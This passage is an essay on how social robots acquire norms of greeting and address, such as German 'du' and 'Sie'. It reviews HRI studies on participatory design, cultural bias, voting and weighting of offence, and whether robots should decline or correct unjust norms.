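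Projects also dropped design plans because of legal worries. One decided against personal greetings such as "Hello Dave, how was your surgery yesterday?" because they required sensitive health data. Another planned to use cameras to distinguish children, disabled people and older people, so that the robot could keep a different distance from each group. It dropped the idea for fear of breaking the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Six of the eight projects avoided anything legally doubtful once they ran into difficulties. Carros and colleagues advise asking the data protection authority before abandoning an idea.

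The third difficulty is that an agreement may not last. Bratteteig and Verne (2018), cited by Winkle and colleagues, note that a machine-learning system keeps developing, so designers can't evaluate it fully within a normal project. It can also be unclear whether people are using the system or training it. Suppose residents agree that their robot should say "Sie", but the robot goes on learning and picks up "du" from visiting grandchildren. The robot no longer follows the residents' decision, even though nobody decided to change it. Updating the robot's language model could have the same effect. The operator can guard against this by making "Sie" a fixed constraint on what the robot learns, and by asking the residents before removing it.

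Some of the German project teams hoped that involving a few users would make the robot credible to everyone else. Evidence from two hospital emergency departments gives this a little support. When staff there helped to introduce an electronic whiteboard, colleagues who had not taken part also accepted it, possibly because they trusted their peers. Such trust is useful to a developer, but people can trust the process and still dislike the robot's manners.

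### People who never chose to meet the robot

Most people who meet a robot in a public place are bystanders, according to *FIT guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a design guide from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. But Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves observe in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* (2025) that designers typically don't consider them.

Bystanders sometimes influence a robot's behaviour. Pelikan and colleagues draw on several field studies of delivery robots and self-driving shuttle buses. Near one school, the buses kept blocking the road while parents dropped off their children, and the parents honked. The operators then delayed the start of the service until after the morning rush. The parents got the change they wanted, but only after a conflict, and the operators made the decision.

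People often adapt to the robots. Cyclists swerve around delivery robots, and passers-by lift them out of the snow. In Finland, supermarkets painted parking areas for the robots and put up signs forbidding bikes there. One window cleaner kicked a delivery robot that had slowed down while passing him. The kick was a kind of feedback, but nothing suggests that anyone who could change how the robot behaves around people at work heard about it.

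Sweden is a rare case where the public helped decide a form of address. The self-driving buses there have crowd-sourced nicknames above their windows, which suits a country where people generally use first names. However, this did not settle how the buses should speak to people.

Pelikan and colleagues recommend studying a place before a robot arrives and working with the people whose activities it will disrupt, such as gardeners, construction workers and maintenance staff. Their framework covers the character of a place, its physical features, what people do there and how they deal with each other. Designers can print it on cards for workshops. Participants could also conclude that robots should stay away at certain times, such as during a festival. So far the researchers have used the framework to teach engineers and to talk with companies and funders. They do not report a project in which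 bystanders used it to decide how a robot should behave.

Høystad interviewed members of the public and held co-creation sessions with them to work out how a robot should show who owns it and what it is for. One of the eight resulting guidelines is that a robot should display a way to contact someone who controls it, much as scaffolding on a pavement carries a company's phone number. In a survey, 62 people rated pictures of robots, and the robots that followed the guidelines scored significantly higher for acceptance. The pictures were AI-generated, so people may react differently to a real robot on the street.

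The guidelines do not cover how a robot should address people. A phone number would still help a passer-by who objects to being called "du" and has no other way to reach the people who chose that word. But a complaint is only a form of consultation, and the operator can ignore it.

Since a railway can't hold a workshop with everyone who passes through Berlin's main station, it could begin with the people who are there all day, such as cleaners, kiosk staff and homeless people, and then recruit travellers at different hours. Someone who works beside the robot may hear its greeting hundreds of times in a shift, while a traveller may hear it once. The railway could try a greeting for a month, let these people decide whether to keep it, and set a date for them to decide again.

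## Does any method avoid building in one group's conventions?

Suppose the cleaners, kiosk staff and travellers at Berlin's main station choose the guide robot's greeting together. A visitor who arrives the next day had no say in it and may have different manners. Fiedler raises this objection to participatory design in *What’s appropriate?!*, and a similar one applies to every other way of supplying a robot's norms:

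1. A robot has to act before it knows anything about the person in front of it.
2. Any way of greeting or addressing someone, including saying nothing, follows some group's convention.
3. The people who wrote, demonstrated or chose that convention for the robot are a limited group.
4. Therefore the robot's first act follows a limited group's conventions, whichever method its makers used.

Step 1 holds in a station but not everywhere, since care-home staff can tell a robot what a resident likes before it meets them. Step 3 is hard to deny, because nobody can consult everyone who will walk past a station robot. Step 2 is the weakest, because a convention can be so widely shared that following it excludes nobody present. For example, *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), which applies design principles for unobtrusive technology to robots, describes a robot that lets people out of a lift before it gets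 in. Few people in Berlin would prefer the opposite convention.

Not every language makes speakers choose between a familiar and a polite "you". Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* compares 207 languages. In 136, the word for "you" is the same however polite the speaker is, while 49 have two levels, like German, and 15 have more. In the other seven, polite speakers mostly avoid saying "you". The sample contains too many European and East Asian languages, and in a more balanced selection about three quarters make no distinction. A robot that speaks a language without this distinction favours no group by its pronoun, though it still has to decide how to use names and titles. Addressing people is harder in Thai or Burmese than in German, because polite speakers use titles and kinship terms instead of pronouns, and the right one can depend on the person's age or rank.

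The argument therefore applies only where the people a robot meets have different conventions. That still includes the choice between "du" and "Sie" in Berlin, and most other choices about greetings and forms of address.

### Who supplies the norms?

In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) studied the people who develop social robots. Tanqueray spent a week observing the 2021 online edition of the leading conference on human-robot interaction and interviewed three developers for one to two hours each.

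One developer said that she first looks for ideas in other researchers' conference work and then tries her own solution on her colleagues. The pandemic had made her rely on them more. She also said that the GDPR made it harder to study anyone else, so data protection law may be narrowing the group whose reactions shape robots. Developers who know little about a field choose whom to consult, and they usually turn to established institutions. One team building a robot for children in hospital asked medical staff what the robot should do and showed them a prototype, though the team also asked the children for their thoughts. Another interviewee said that developers' own view of society shapes what they build, "and there's no way to get out of that".

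One conference and three interviews provide only limited evidence of how developers work. Tanqueray and Larsson warn that a conference held online during a pandemic may not reflect developers' usual practice.

There is much more data on the people who take part in robot experiments. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the same conference, published between 2006 and 2022. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of the 272 study locations named in the papers, 203 were in Western countries, including 112 in the United States. Japan came second with 42, so the bias is towards rich countries as well as Western ones. Of the 9,977 participants whose nationality is known, 79 per cent were from Western countries. The United States supplied about 15 times as many of these participants as its share of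 the world's population would predict, and India about a tenth as many.

These figures are uncertain because only 259 of the studies gave a location and only 68 counted participants by nationality. They also describe the people who tried the robots, not the people who designed them. But if designers adjust a robot until participants like it, its manners will suit those participants. Researchers' assumptions can also determine who takes part. Seaborn and colleagues cite a study that recruited at a women's college because "typically women are in charge of cleaning their houses".

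Developers outside the West can have a narrow view of their society too. *Towards a Socio-Legal Robotics* (Larsson, Liinason and colleagues, 2023) cites Šabanović's finding that researchers in Japan are expected to reproduce conservative values so that consumers will accept their robots. This expectation treats Japan as if everyone there shared one culture.

Manners supplied by one group may still suit other people. A designer in Ohio may write a greeting that people in Mumbai like, but somebody has to check. Seaborn and colleagues give the example of Rea, Schneider and Kanda, who asked participants how polite or rude their robot's phrases were instead of deciding this themselves.

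### Four troubles with following norms

In *The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots* (2023), philosophers of technology Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert argue that a robot can follow social norms and still treat people badly. Four of the troubles concern whose norms the robot follows, and the other three concern how norms persist and change.

Norm bias is people's tendency to favour their own group's way of doing things, often without knowing that there is another. A British visitor, for example, may hold out a hand to a Dutch acquaintance who is leaning in for three kisses. This bias mainly affects fixed norms. Coggins and Steinert imagine a western European company that asks experts and service workers how a robot receptionist should behave. Most of the people consulted are Christian or not religious, and they include the local norm that people uncover their faces when they enter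 a workplace. The robot politely asks every visitor to uncover their face, which gives some Muslim women reason to feel insulted. (The example mentions the hijab, which normally leaves the face visible, so it fits the niqab better.) A single woman who wears a niqab could have pointed out the mistake, but consulting ten times as many people from the same majority would not have helped.

Paternalism means deciding for other people what is good for them. It is a risk wherever experts choose the norms, as when a fitness instructor taught Pepper how to treat the runners it coached. One of Coggins and Steinert's examples is a robot that ignores commands containing swear words, so its users have to avoid swearing. The charge of paternalism is strongest when a robot pressures people to change their behaviour, such as by telling patients to lose weight when they have not asked for advice. It is much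 weaker for greetings, because a robot that says "Sie" may annoy a traveller but doesn't require the traveller to do anything.

Letting users decide reduces paternalism but can lead to the tyranny of the majority. If 51 out of 100 people vote for a norm, the robot will behave inappropriately in the eyes of the other 49. A designer could require a much larger majority, but then old norms would survive mainly because few alternatives could win enough votes. Some learning methods have the same problem without a vote. Dempster's rule, for instance, can turn a six-to-four split among informants into near certainty, and averaging people's ratings hides their disagreement.

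Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because they think the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite research by Prentice and Miller on American students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking but took part because they believed their friends approved of it. A robot that learns by observation or from surveys would record such a norm as popular and start to follow it, which would give everyone further false evidence that the others support it.

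Coggins and Steinert suggest focus groups in which researchers ask people whether they really endorse a norm. But people who hide their opinion from their neighbours may also hide it in a focus group with them. It would probably work better to ask each resident privately what they would like the robot to call them and what they think most other residents would like. If 70 out of 100 residents want the robot to use first names but only 20 think that most others do, the norm of formal address rests on a misunderstanding. A robot that only watches how residents address each other can't detect this.

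### A vote on "du" and "Sie"

Majority voting also ignores how much people mind the result. Suppose 100 people use a robot that has to address them all in the same way. Sixty prefer the informal "du" and 40 the formal "Sie", and an unwanted "du" offends people three times as much as an unwanted "Sie". A majority vote would choose "du", even though "Sie" would cause less offence overall.

| Form used for everyone | People who get the wrong form | Offence per person | Total offence |
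|---|---|---|---|
| "du" | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| "Sie" | 60 | 1 | 60 |

The majority's choice, "du", causes twice as much offence as "Sie". "Du" would be better only if an unwanted "du" were less than 1.5 times as offensive as an unwanted "Sie", because 40 × 1.5 = 60.

Whoever sets the weight at 3 has therefore chosen the norm. A simple vote doesn't avoid this, since it gives every objection a weight of 1. Asking people how much they would mind is better than guessing, but people use rating scales differently, and anyone who wants their preferred norm to win has a reason to exaggerate.

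A designer could also argue that a mistaken "du" is harder to undo, because, as Helmbrecht notes, two German speakers who have agreed on "du" can't go back to "Sie". But this is a rule of German manners. Russian speakers can switch from the polite form to the familiar one and back, so the argument would be weaker for a robot speaking Russian.

The result also depends on whether the designer counts people or greetings. Suppose one of the 60 who prefer "du" works at a kiosk beside the robot and hears its greeting 200 times in a shift, while everyone else hears it once. If the designer counts greetings, "Sie" causes 59 + 200 = 259 units of offence and "du" still causes 120, so the calculation favours "du". This assumes that the two-hundredth "Sie" bothers the kiosk worker as much as the first, but the worker may well have stopped noticing by then or become more annoyed.

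### Asking people, or letting them set the robot

Instead of applying one rule to everyone, the robot could ask each person what they prefer. This limits the harm to a sentence or two, but the question itself follows a convention. In Sweden before the late 1960s, the older or higher-ranking of two people was expected to propose calling each other "du", and German etiquette has a similar custom. An older traveller may therefore find it forward of a robot to ask. In German, even an open question such as "What should I call you?" makes the robot choose a form, because it has to say either "Wie soll ich Sie nennen?" or "Wie soll ich dich nennen?"

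Questions also limit the answers people can give. Larsson and colleagues quote Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary, on going through airport security. Staff sometimes ask, in front of a queue of curious travellers, whether Costanza-Chock would prefer to be searched by a man or a woman, but "neither" is "an honest but unacceptable response". A robot that asks people in a station whether they are "Herr" or "Frau" would put some of them in the same position.

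A touch screen can let people choose a language and form of address before the robot speaks to them. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people from companies and public bodies in Dubai that had used social robots. Most preferred robots that people can talk to, but one considered a touch screen more important because it would suit a more diverse public. However, a touch screen would not suit people who can't see or read it, and somebody still has to decide which options to list.

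Robots that users can adjust also have one group's conventions built in. *SoGuDiff* (2026) presents a system for steering how a robot moves among people. The robot's style can vary along four dimensions, which the researchers based on conventions such as keeping one's distance and not walking through groups. A user who objects to a habit outside these dimensions cannot change it.

Even when a robot's settings are adjustable, the person it is dealing with may not control them. In a care home, the staff may set the robot for the residents, and two residents in the same lounge may want it to behave differently. Bystanders usually have no access to the settings. Many people never change the settings on any device, so whoever chooses the default still decides how the robot treats most of its users.

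### Saying as little as possible

A robot that doesn't speak has the advantage of never having to choose between "du" and "Sie", the informal and formal German words for "you". But it still has to move, and Francis and colleagues point out that many of the skills a robot needs for sharing space are matters of convention rather than efficiency. *Equanimity in HRI* includes respect for social norms among its principles, acknowledges that these norms differ between cultures, and recommends that designers develop local solutions with users.

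Even a silent robot can convey cultural meaning through its appearance. One of the Dubai interviewees praised Pepper, which is about four feet tall, because it "looks up at you, it gives you respect". Others described a police-like patrol robot that people were scared to approach. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study that discussed wellbeing robots with community members, one participant asked why robots are always white and whether their eyes follow white or Western norms. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) considers children with a language disorder and children who have had to flee their homes. It concludes that a robot's appearance and voice have cultural meaning regardless of what it says, and recommends letting children choose how they engage with the robot.

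People may expect a robot to talk anyway. At Expo 2020, a world's fair in Dubai, visitors spoke to a delivery robot and gave it orders because, as one interviewee put it, they assumed it would answer "just because it is a robot". They kept getting in its way even though a recorded voice announced that it was making a delivery. Stopping the robot until they got bored worked best. When the same robot delivered goods in a residential area for a year and a half, people played with it less and understood what it was for. People may therefore accept a quiet robot more easily where its job is obvious and they see it every day.

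### Conventions that belong only to robots

The most direct reply to the argument is to invent conventions that belong to no human group. People already seem to accept robots behaving differently from humans in some ways, such as waiting for a lift outside the queue.

Inventing words is harder. In Malay, the native words for "you" are all informal to some degree, so language planners created "anda" as a neutral one. According to LibreTexts' *Other ways of marking politeness*, people rarely use it in conversation. The Swedish authorities also failed to make "ni" an acceptable polite "you". It had an old reputation for rudeness, and most people could not feel civil saying it. "Du" became the usual form for almost everyone instead.

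A new light or sound could work despite these failures, because people would have no old habits to give up. But they would have to learn what it means, so at first it would suit daily commuters better than tourists. Its inventors, also a limited group, would choose its colour, volume and meaning.

*A Robot Among People* (2026) likewise argues that robots need not imitate human behaviour, but says that avoiding imitation doesn't make them neutral. A robot that calms a group down and a robot that brings the group's shared concerns into the open reflect different ideas of how people should live together. The paper calls such ideas normative "whether designers acknowledge them or not". A new signal can avoid the choice between a bow and a handshake, but someone still has to decide what the robot should use it for.

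### Offering several sets of manners

The Dubai interviewees wanted robots to cater for more languages and cultures. The United Arab Emirates has residents of more than 200 nationalities, while the CARESSES care-home trial had profiles for three cultures, so any realistic set of profiles will leave people out. One interviewee suggested that a lifelike android could wear an abaya or a kandura, traditional dress in the region. This might please some people there, but many residents wear neither. All ten interviewees were speaking for their customers, who did not take part in the study.

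Sorting robots' manners by nationality may be a mistake. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites an experiment by Marchesi and colleagues with participants from the United States and China. Participants' individual cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of how far they socially included robots. A menu that offers "formal or informal" and "closer or farther away" would therefore probably serve people better than one that offers "German" or "Arab". People also wouldn't have to declare an identity to get the manners they like.

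Each language still needs its own rules. German and French both have a familiar and a polite "you", but a designer can't simply replace every "Sie" with "vous", because speakers of the two languages use these forms differently. Helmbrecht notes that a German speaker uses the familiar form with a new mother-in-law, while a French speaker uses the polite one.

However good the menu is, the robot has to act before anyone has chosen from it. If it guesses from the person's apparent group, it again relies on assumptions about that group.

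### How the methods differ

None of these methods is neutral, but some let people do much more about an unwanted "du" than others. Larsson and colleagues distinguish three places where norms enter a robot: its design, the data it learns from, and its adaptation to individuals during use. A single robot can combine all three, so a traveller who hears "du" can't tell whether it came from a script, a language model or the robot's adaptation to the previous passenger.

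| Method | Whose conventions enter | Can outsiders see them? | Who can change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written script or rule | Designers and the people they consult | Yes, if the owner publishes the text; much less easily if the rule is a number in a movement planner | The owner or maker, by editing it |
| Cultural profiles | Experts, and the groups they describe | Yes, if the developer publishes the profiles | The developer; users can correct guesses about themselves |
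| Observation | Whoever happens to be nearby | Only if the program stores readable rules | The developer, or people nearby if enough of them change their behaviour |
| Rated examples | The raters | Partly, if researchers publish the separate ratings and who gave them | Researchers, by collecting new ratings |
| Language model | People who wrote the training text or rated answers | Mostly through tests such as Ng and Kasneci's audit | The model's developer; the robot's maker can add instructions |
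| Workshop or live teaching | The participants or the teacher | Workshop decisions, if someone writes them down; live teaching may leave no readable rule | Participants, for as long as they have access to the settings |

A rule written by a narrow group, such as a script that has the robot say "du", can be easier to find and change than a habit that thousands of people contributed to. Nobody may be able to trace why a robot stops a little farther away from some passengers than from others.

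Where people are known to differ, as on "du" or "Sie", this favours a written default that the robot drops as soon as someone asks for the other form. Learning is more useful for timing and movement, which are hard to put into words, provided that someone regularly compares how the robot treats different people. However, seeing a norm is of limited use without the power to change it. Only Deutsche Bahn could decide to change SEMMI's "du" to "Sie", for example, although everyone who met the robot in Berlin could hear which form it used.

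## Should a robot follow a norm that is accepted but unjust?

A norm can be unfair to somebody even if nearly everyone in a station supports it. Suppose staff at Berlin's main station address most passengers with the formal "Sie" but homeless people with the informal "du". A guide robot that learned how to address people from the staff would do the same, and most passengers might not object.

In *What’s appropriate?!*, Fiedler argues that robots should act on just norms rather than merely common ones. If a society systematically oppresses minorities, she reasons, many of its accepted norms are oppressive too, and a robot that follows them helps the oppression continue. She also encourages engineers to build robots that defy established norms, including "queer robots" and "counter-stereotypical robots".

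A norm can be widely accepted and still be unjust. Coggins and Steinert point out that white Americans once generally endorsed racial segregation. A station robot that followed the accepted norms of that time would have sent Black passengers to a separate waiting room.

The argument doesn't identify which of today's norms are unjust, though. Queuing is also widely accepted, and a robot that defied it would only annoy people. Fiedler says that when she presented her argument at the 2024 WeRobot conference, she left open what makes a norm just.

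### Why people keep norms they no longer believe in

Coggins and Steinert's other three troubles concern how norms persist and change. They call one "paths of least resistance", a phrase from the sociologist Allan Johnson. People often go on following a norm they have rejected, because it is familiar and doing otherwise takes effort. For example, a company's staff may believe in treating male and female managers alike but still listen less carefully to the women. If the company asks them to design a robot, they may give it a male voice for issuing instructions and a female voice for helping people. The robot would then reinforce a norm that its designers want to abandon.

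This differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately dislike a norm but think others support it. Here everyone may know that the others disapprove too. Asking people privately would reveal their disapproval, but it wouldn't change their habits. A robot that learned from their answers would therefore behave differently from one that learned by watching them, and the answers would be the better guide.

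Norms can also become outdated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, handshakes went from polite to dangerous within weeks, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have behaved badly. But it is hard for a robot to know when to update a norm, because the first people to abandon it look just like people who are breaking it. Coggins and Steinert give the example of executives who wore casual clothes to the office before this was normal. A robot that updates too quickly copies somebody's rudeness, though waiting too long helps to keep an old norm alive.

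Finally, robots can change norms even when their makers want them to follow existing ones. A care robot with a nurse's good manners still can't give out medicine, so patients have to learn what not to ask it and nurses have to remind them. Over time, people may also come to accept that a machine can do the comforting. Coggins and Steinert add that some long-term users of voice assistants speak to other people in commands more often. They cite a 2019 British survey in which more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants, though this doesn't prove that those users are also rude to people.

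### Can a robot's words weaken a norm?

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether a robot can change people's moral judgements by accident. They were concerned that robot software commonly asks what a person means by an ambiguous request before it checks whether the request is acceptable. If a passenger tells a robot to throw a homeless man out of the station and the robot asks "Which one?", it seems willing to throw someone out, even if it would later refuse.

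In the experiment, 58 Americans recruited online watched videos of a Pepper robot in a laboratory. Half saw a man ask Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The others saw the same exchange, except that the man asked Pepper to inspect the computer. Before and after this video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer.

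At first, both groups considered it wrong, with an average rating of about 2. After the videos, ratings rose about one standard deviation more among those who had seen the exchange about knocking one over than among the others. The plausible range for this difference was 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations, so even the lower end is a medium effect. Participants also became more likely to think the robot itself would consider the action permissible.

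The experiment doesn't establish that the robot's question caused the change. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request could have done so, since people may have assumed he had a good reason. A third group, in which the man made the same request and Pepper refused or said nothing, would have separated the two explanations. Participants also gave their second rating immediately after a ten-second video, so nobody knows whether the effect would last or influence what people do.

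A robot should still check whether a request is morally acceptable before asking about its details, because it loses nothing by doing so. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) adds that other parts of a robot's language software may bypass its moral reasoning in the same way.

Evidence from chatbots makes such influence more plausible. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that language models persuaded people as much as human advisers did in everyday moral dilemmas, even though people rated the human advisers as more trustworthy. But those people were receiving advice, whereas Pepper only asked a question.

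### Robots that answer sexist abuse

If a robot can weaken a norm, it may also be able to strengthen a better one. Katie Winkle, who also led the work on LEADOR, tested this with a robot that responds to sexist abuse. A UNESCO report had criticised female-voiced digital assistants for staying obliging when users insult them, because this could teach people to expect the same of women.

Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. A robot head called Sara, with a female face and voice, encouraged a young man and a young woman to study robotics. It said that it would especially like to work with girls, because "the future is too important to be left to men". In the version for older pupils, the man told Sara to shut up, called it an idiot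 and said that girls should be in the kitchen. Younger pupils heard a milder insult. Each pupil then saw one of three replies:

- **Refusal:** Sara said "I won't respond to that", a reply that Apple's Siri gave to insults at the time.
- **Reason:** Sara said that this wasn't true, because teams with both men and women make better robots.
- **Counterattack:** Sara called the man an idiot (or stupid, for younger pupils) and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

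Girls found Sara most credible when it gave a reason and least credible when it refused to respond. The reply made no significant difference to boys' credibility ratings. Among girls who saw the counterattack, interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4, although Sara was meant to increase it. Winkle and colleagues suggest that these girls may have imagined the robot insulting them too.

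The most hopeful result is also one of the least certain. Boys who heard the reason agreed slightly less afterwards that girls find computer science harder (1.41, down from 1.66). The p-value was 0.023, but the study included at least 24 such before-and-after comparisons, and we would expect about one to reach the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, a follow-up study, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues showed the older pupils' videos, dubbed or subtitled, to adults at universities in the United States (66 people), Japan (77) and Sweden (82). Sara was again more credible when it gave a reason than when it refused to respond. The evidence for this was moderate, with the data about eight times more probable if there was a real difference than if there was none. The effect appeared similar for men and women and in all three countries. Winkle and colleagues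 write in their discussion that the reason also did better than the counterattack, but the evidence for this in their analysis was inconclusive. This time, no reply noticeably affected gender bias.

Participants also chose the kind of reply they thought best from a list that did not include giving a reason. In every country, the most popular choice was to show understanding without apologising. No women in Sweden or the United States wanted the robot to apologise, but about a quarter of both women and men in Japan did. The counterattack was the second most popular choice in Sweden and the United States and the least popular in Japan. These differences may not all be cultural, because the Japanese participants had studied different subjects and watched Western actors with subtitles.

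*Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites both studies in support of making norm-breaking a design goal from the start, but they support a narrower conclusion. Sara broke the expectation that women, and machines with women's voices, stay polite when insulted, but also enforced a norm against abuse, which much of the audience probably shared. Neither study shows how people react when a robot opposes a norm that they themselves support.

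The studies also measured onlookers' opinions, and the best reply for onlookers may not be the best one for the offender. Winkle and colleagues cite Korean research by Chin and colleagues in which abusers felt the most guilt after empathetic replies, nearly all of them apologetic.

### Two frameworks for choosing better norms

Fiedler proposes two ways of deciding what a just robot would do. The first is Ethics by Design, which Brey and Dainow developed for AI in general. It gives designers six values, along with methods for building them in at each stage of a project. The table applies the values to the guide robot, partly following Fiedler's suggestions for robots.

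| Value | What it could require of the guide robot |
|---|---|
| Respect for human agency | Let people choose how the robot addresses them |
| Privacy | Don't collect personal data in order to treat individuals differently |
| Fairness | Treat everyone equally, without bias |
| Well-being | Help people with their own particular needs |
| Transparency | Make clear why the robot speaks as it does |
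| Accountability | Name somebody who is responsible for the greeting |

These values rule out saying "du" only to homeless people, because that is unequal treatment, but they don't settle which form the robot should use for everyone. A robot that greets all passengers with "du" can be just as fair, private and transparent as one that greets them all with "Sie". Well-being is the most useful of these values for choosing between the two forms, but only if somebody knows how much each form upsets people.

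The values can also conflict. If a kiosk worker asks the robot to call her "du", it has to recognise her the next day to respect her choice, which means storing personal data about her. Brey and Dainow allow designers to alter the list of values, but that doesn't tell them which value should give way here. (She could press a button each morning, though she would probably soon stop bothering.)

Fiedler's other proposal is Robots for Social Justice, a framework by Zhu and colleagues for assessing whether a robot expands what people can do and be. It draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central human capabilities, which include health, play and affiliation. *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI* (2021) found that most of the research it examined was not explicitly motivated by such capabilities. The rest concentrated on a few, such as health and education. Forms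 of address belong under affiliation, which for Nussbaum includes being able to live with others as someone of equal worth.

Zhu and colleagues tell engineers to start from the struggles and preferences of a specific community, according to *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026). This is useful advice for the guide robot. Engineers who asked homeless people at the station might learn that "du" from a stranger is one more sign of disrespect, or that "Sie" makes a machine sound like a police officer. But a station contains many communities, and they may want different things.

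Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka find a deeper gap. Zhu and colleagues want an equitable distribution of opportunities and resources but don't say on what basis people should receive them. Philosophers have given incompatible answers, and Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka compare six conceptions of justice. Four of them would lead to different ways of choosing the greeting:

- On a fundamental-rights view, everyone should have an equal say.
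- On a social-justice view, groups that others have marginalised should be able to define their own needs, which may mean giving them more say.
- A utilitarian would choose whichever form does the most good overall, regardless of who benefits.
- A communitarian would look to the values and practices of the community itself.

On the communitarian view, a community's shared practices help to determine what is just. Fiedler can tell designers to prefer just norms to accepted ones only if she rejects this view or at least limits it. There are good reasons to limit it, since homeless people are also members of the community and may never have accepted the practice. But that is a philosophical argument, and neither framework includes it for the designer.

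### The case for leaving norms alone

A designer who overrides a local norm is again deciding for other people what is good for them. Fiedler's proposal is still open to the charge of paternalism, even though her aims are good. It would also permit a designer who thought that women should defer to men to build a robot that opposes a more equal local norm.

People may also reject a robot that challenges their manners. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) reports that most people expect service robots to be submissive. It summarises earlier research in which a cleaning robot at a train station asked passers-by to step aside so that it could continue, and most people found its assertive behaviour inappropriate. A robot that challenged their manners would be asking more of them than to step aside.

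It is also unclear what entitles a railway company to correct its passengers' norms. People who buy a train ticket from Deutsche Bahn haven't asked it to teach them how to treat each other, and those who dislike what the robot says can't easily use another station. The railway's managers have no special knowledge of justice, and a mistake in the robot's software would affect far more people than one rude clerk could.

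The usual reply is that a robot also takes a side when it copies a norm. A robot that says "du" to homeless people all day repeats the insult and makes it look normal. People may even hold a robot responsible for failing to act. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that participants in both Japan and the United States put more blame on robots that failed to intervene in moral dilemmas, though those dilemmas were much more serious than a choice of pronoun.

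This reply is correct that a company can't avoid responsibility by copying its customers, but it doesn't show that the company's judgement is better than theirs. The people whom a norm harms have a better claim to decide whether the robot should follow it, and asking them also weakens the charge of paternalism. A company doesn't need a mandate to treat its own customers equally, but it would need a much better justification for telling them how to treat each other.

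The risk of rejection also depends on what the robot does. The cleaning robot needed people to move out of its way, while Sara answered an insult. Giving a reason made Sara seem more credible and no less suited to its job, at least to people watching a short video.

### Declining to take part and correcting people

A robot can oppose a norm by declining to follow it or by correcting people who do. Much of the disagreement is resolved once a designer distinguishes between these responses.

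| Norm | The robot copies it | The robot declines | The robot corrects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say "du" only to homeless people | Says "du" only to homeless people | Uses the same form for everyone | Tells a guard to say "Sie" |
| Female assistants stay meek when insulted | Apologises | Says that it won't respond | Explains why the remark is wrong |
| Colleagues ignore female managers | Uses a male voice for instructions | Doesn't match its voice to the task | Reminds staff to listen to a manager |

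A robot that declines to follow an unjust norm imposes very little on anyone. A passenger who thinks that homeless people deserve only the informal "du" loses nothing when the robot addresses them with the formal "Sie". The objections about paternalism and the company's mandate therefore have little force against declining.

Correcting people requires much more, because the robot has to listen to conversations that don't involve it and can easily misunderstand them. If it hears a guard say "du" to a homeless man, it can't tell whether the guard is being disrespectful or the two are old friends. Wen and Williams support robots that speak up about norm violations but worry about "norm policing", in which robots become surveillance machines or tools of state oppression. Participants in Mott's *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (2024) had similar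 concerns about surveillance and power. They also disagreed about whether everybody is responsible for responding to bad behaviour or whether it depends on one's role.

A correction can also be too harsh. *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) cites earlier research in which people liked a robot less when its refusal of an improper command was out of proportion to the offence. In the paper's own experiment, according to Winkle and colleagues, people considered it more acceptable for a male robot to refuse than for a female one. When a robot opposes a sexist norm, people may therefore judge it less favourably because of that same norm.

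Refusing to respond also has weaknesses. The girls in the Swedish school found Sara least credible when it refused, and an American woman in the follow-up called this reply "a missed opportunity to advocate for women". Refusing doesn't always prevent conflict either. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot with a female voice that answered visitors' questions in a cathedral. After the robot ended a conversation with a group that kept straying from the subject, one of them called the robot "a whore".

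People do not necessarily follow a robot's good example. Winkle and colleagues mention a Japanese study by Maeda and colleagues in which people were less inclined to litter after watching a person pick up litter, but felt less guilty about littering after watching a robot do it. A station robot that says "Sie" to everyone might have no effect on how the guards speak.

The robot should still decline to follow the norm, because the reason for declining is to avoid insulting the person in front of it, whether or not anyone follows its example. Correcting people is easier to justify when they abuse the robot or someone it is talking to, since it doesn't have to eavesdrop. In those cases, the experiments favour giving a short reason over staying silent. The robot should not intervene between the guard and the homeless man. When the man comes over to ask about a train, it can greet him as it greets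 everyone else, and call him "du" if he asks it to.
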